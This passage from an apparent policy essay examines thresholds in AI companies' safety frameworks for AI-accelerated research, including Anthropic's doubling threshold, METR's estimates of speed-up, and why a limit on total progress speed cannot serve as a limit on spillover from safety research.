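Some companies already have a threshold for the speed of AI progress, but it covers progress from all sources. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for automated research. If a company's AI systems improve their successors, the technology could advance too fast for anyone to check, and other dangerous abilities might follow quickly.

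Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if the company sees, or expects, AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. OpenAI has a comparable test in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which defines the highest level of AI self-improvement partly as a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

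"Twice the rate" means two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not the 18-fold gain the phrase might suggest. If computing power still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of progress on methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

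Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers pointed out that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. A company that set its limit at doubled productivity would reach it long before AI progress doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that methods depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. On that assumption, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Cotra roughly estimates ten times, because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

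### What METR and Anthropic reported in November

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR says both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

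Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

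The words "or expect" strengthen the policy, because a company that waited for several generations of measured results would not learn that progress had doubled until a year or more later. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same subject and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

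Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as ambitious security research, alignment assessments, and central logs of all its critical AI development work. The company does not promise to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations alone, because it fears that less careful rivals would take the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the company's October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The logs could still help with a spillover limit, since an auditor could use them to trace a new training method back to the safety project it came from.

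### Why a limit on total speed is not a limit on spillover

A company that doubled its rate of progress entirely through capability research would cross Anthropic's threshold without any spillover. If it instead progressed at its usual speed but got most of its new methods from its safety team, it would exceed a spillover limit but stay under Anthropic's threshold.

Measurements of speed-ups in progress are also far too imprecise for enforcing a limit on spillover from safety research. A speed-up of 1.1 sustained for a year amounts to about 36 extra days of progress, and a speed-up of 2.9 amounts to about 690. A yearly spillover budget of 30 days for the whole field would be too small to detect within that range.

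The two limits affect each other because the same improvement equals fewer days of progress when progress is faster. If yearly efficiency growth rose from threefold to ninefold, the 3% compute saving would fall from about 10 days to 5, so a project limit of 5 days would reject the method at the slower pace and accept it at the faster one. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project believe a day matters more when AI is advancing quickly. If they are right, the limit should become stricter as progress speeds up. A law could do this by automatically lowering the spillover limit once a company, or the evaluators inside it, reported that progress had doubled.
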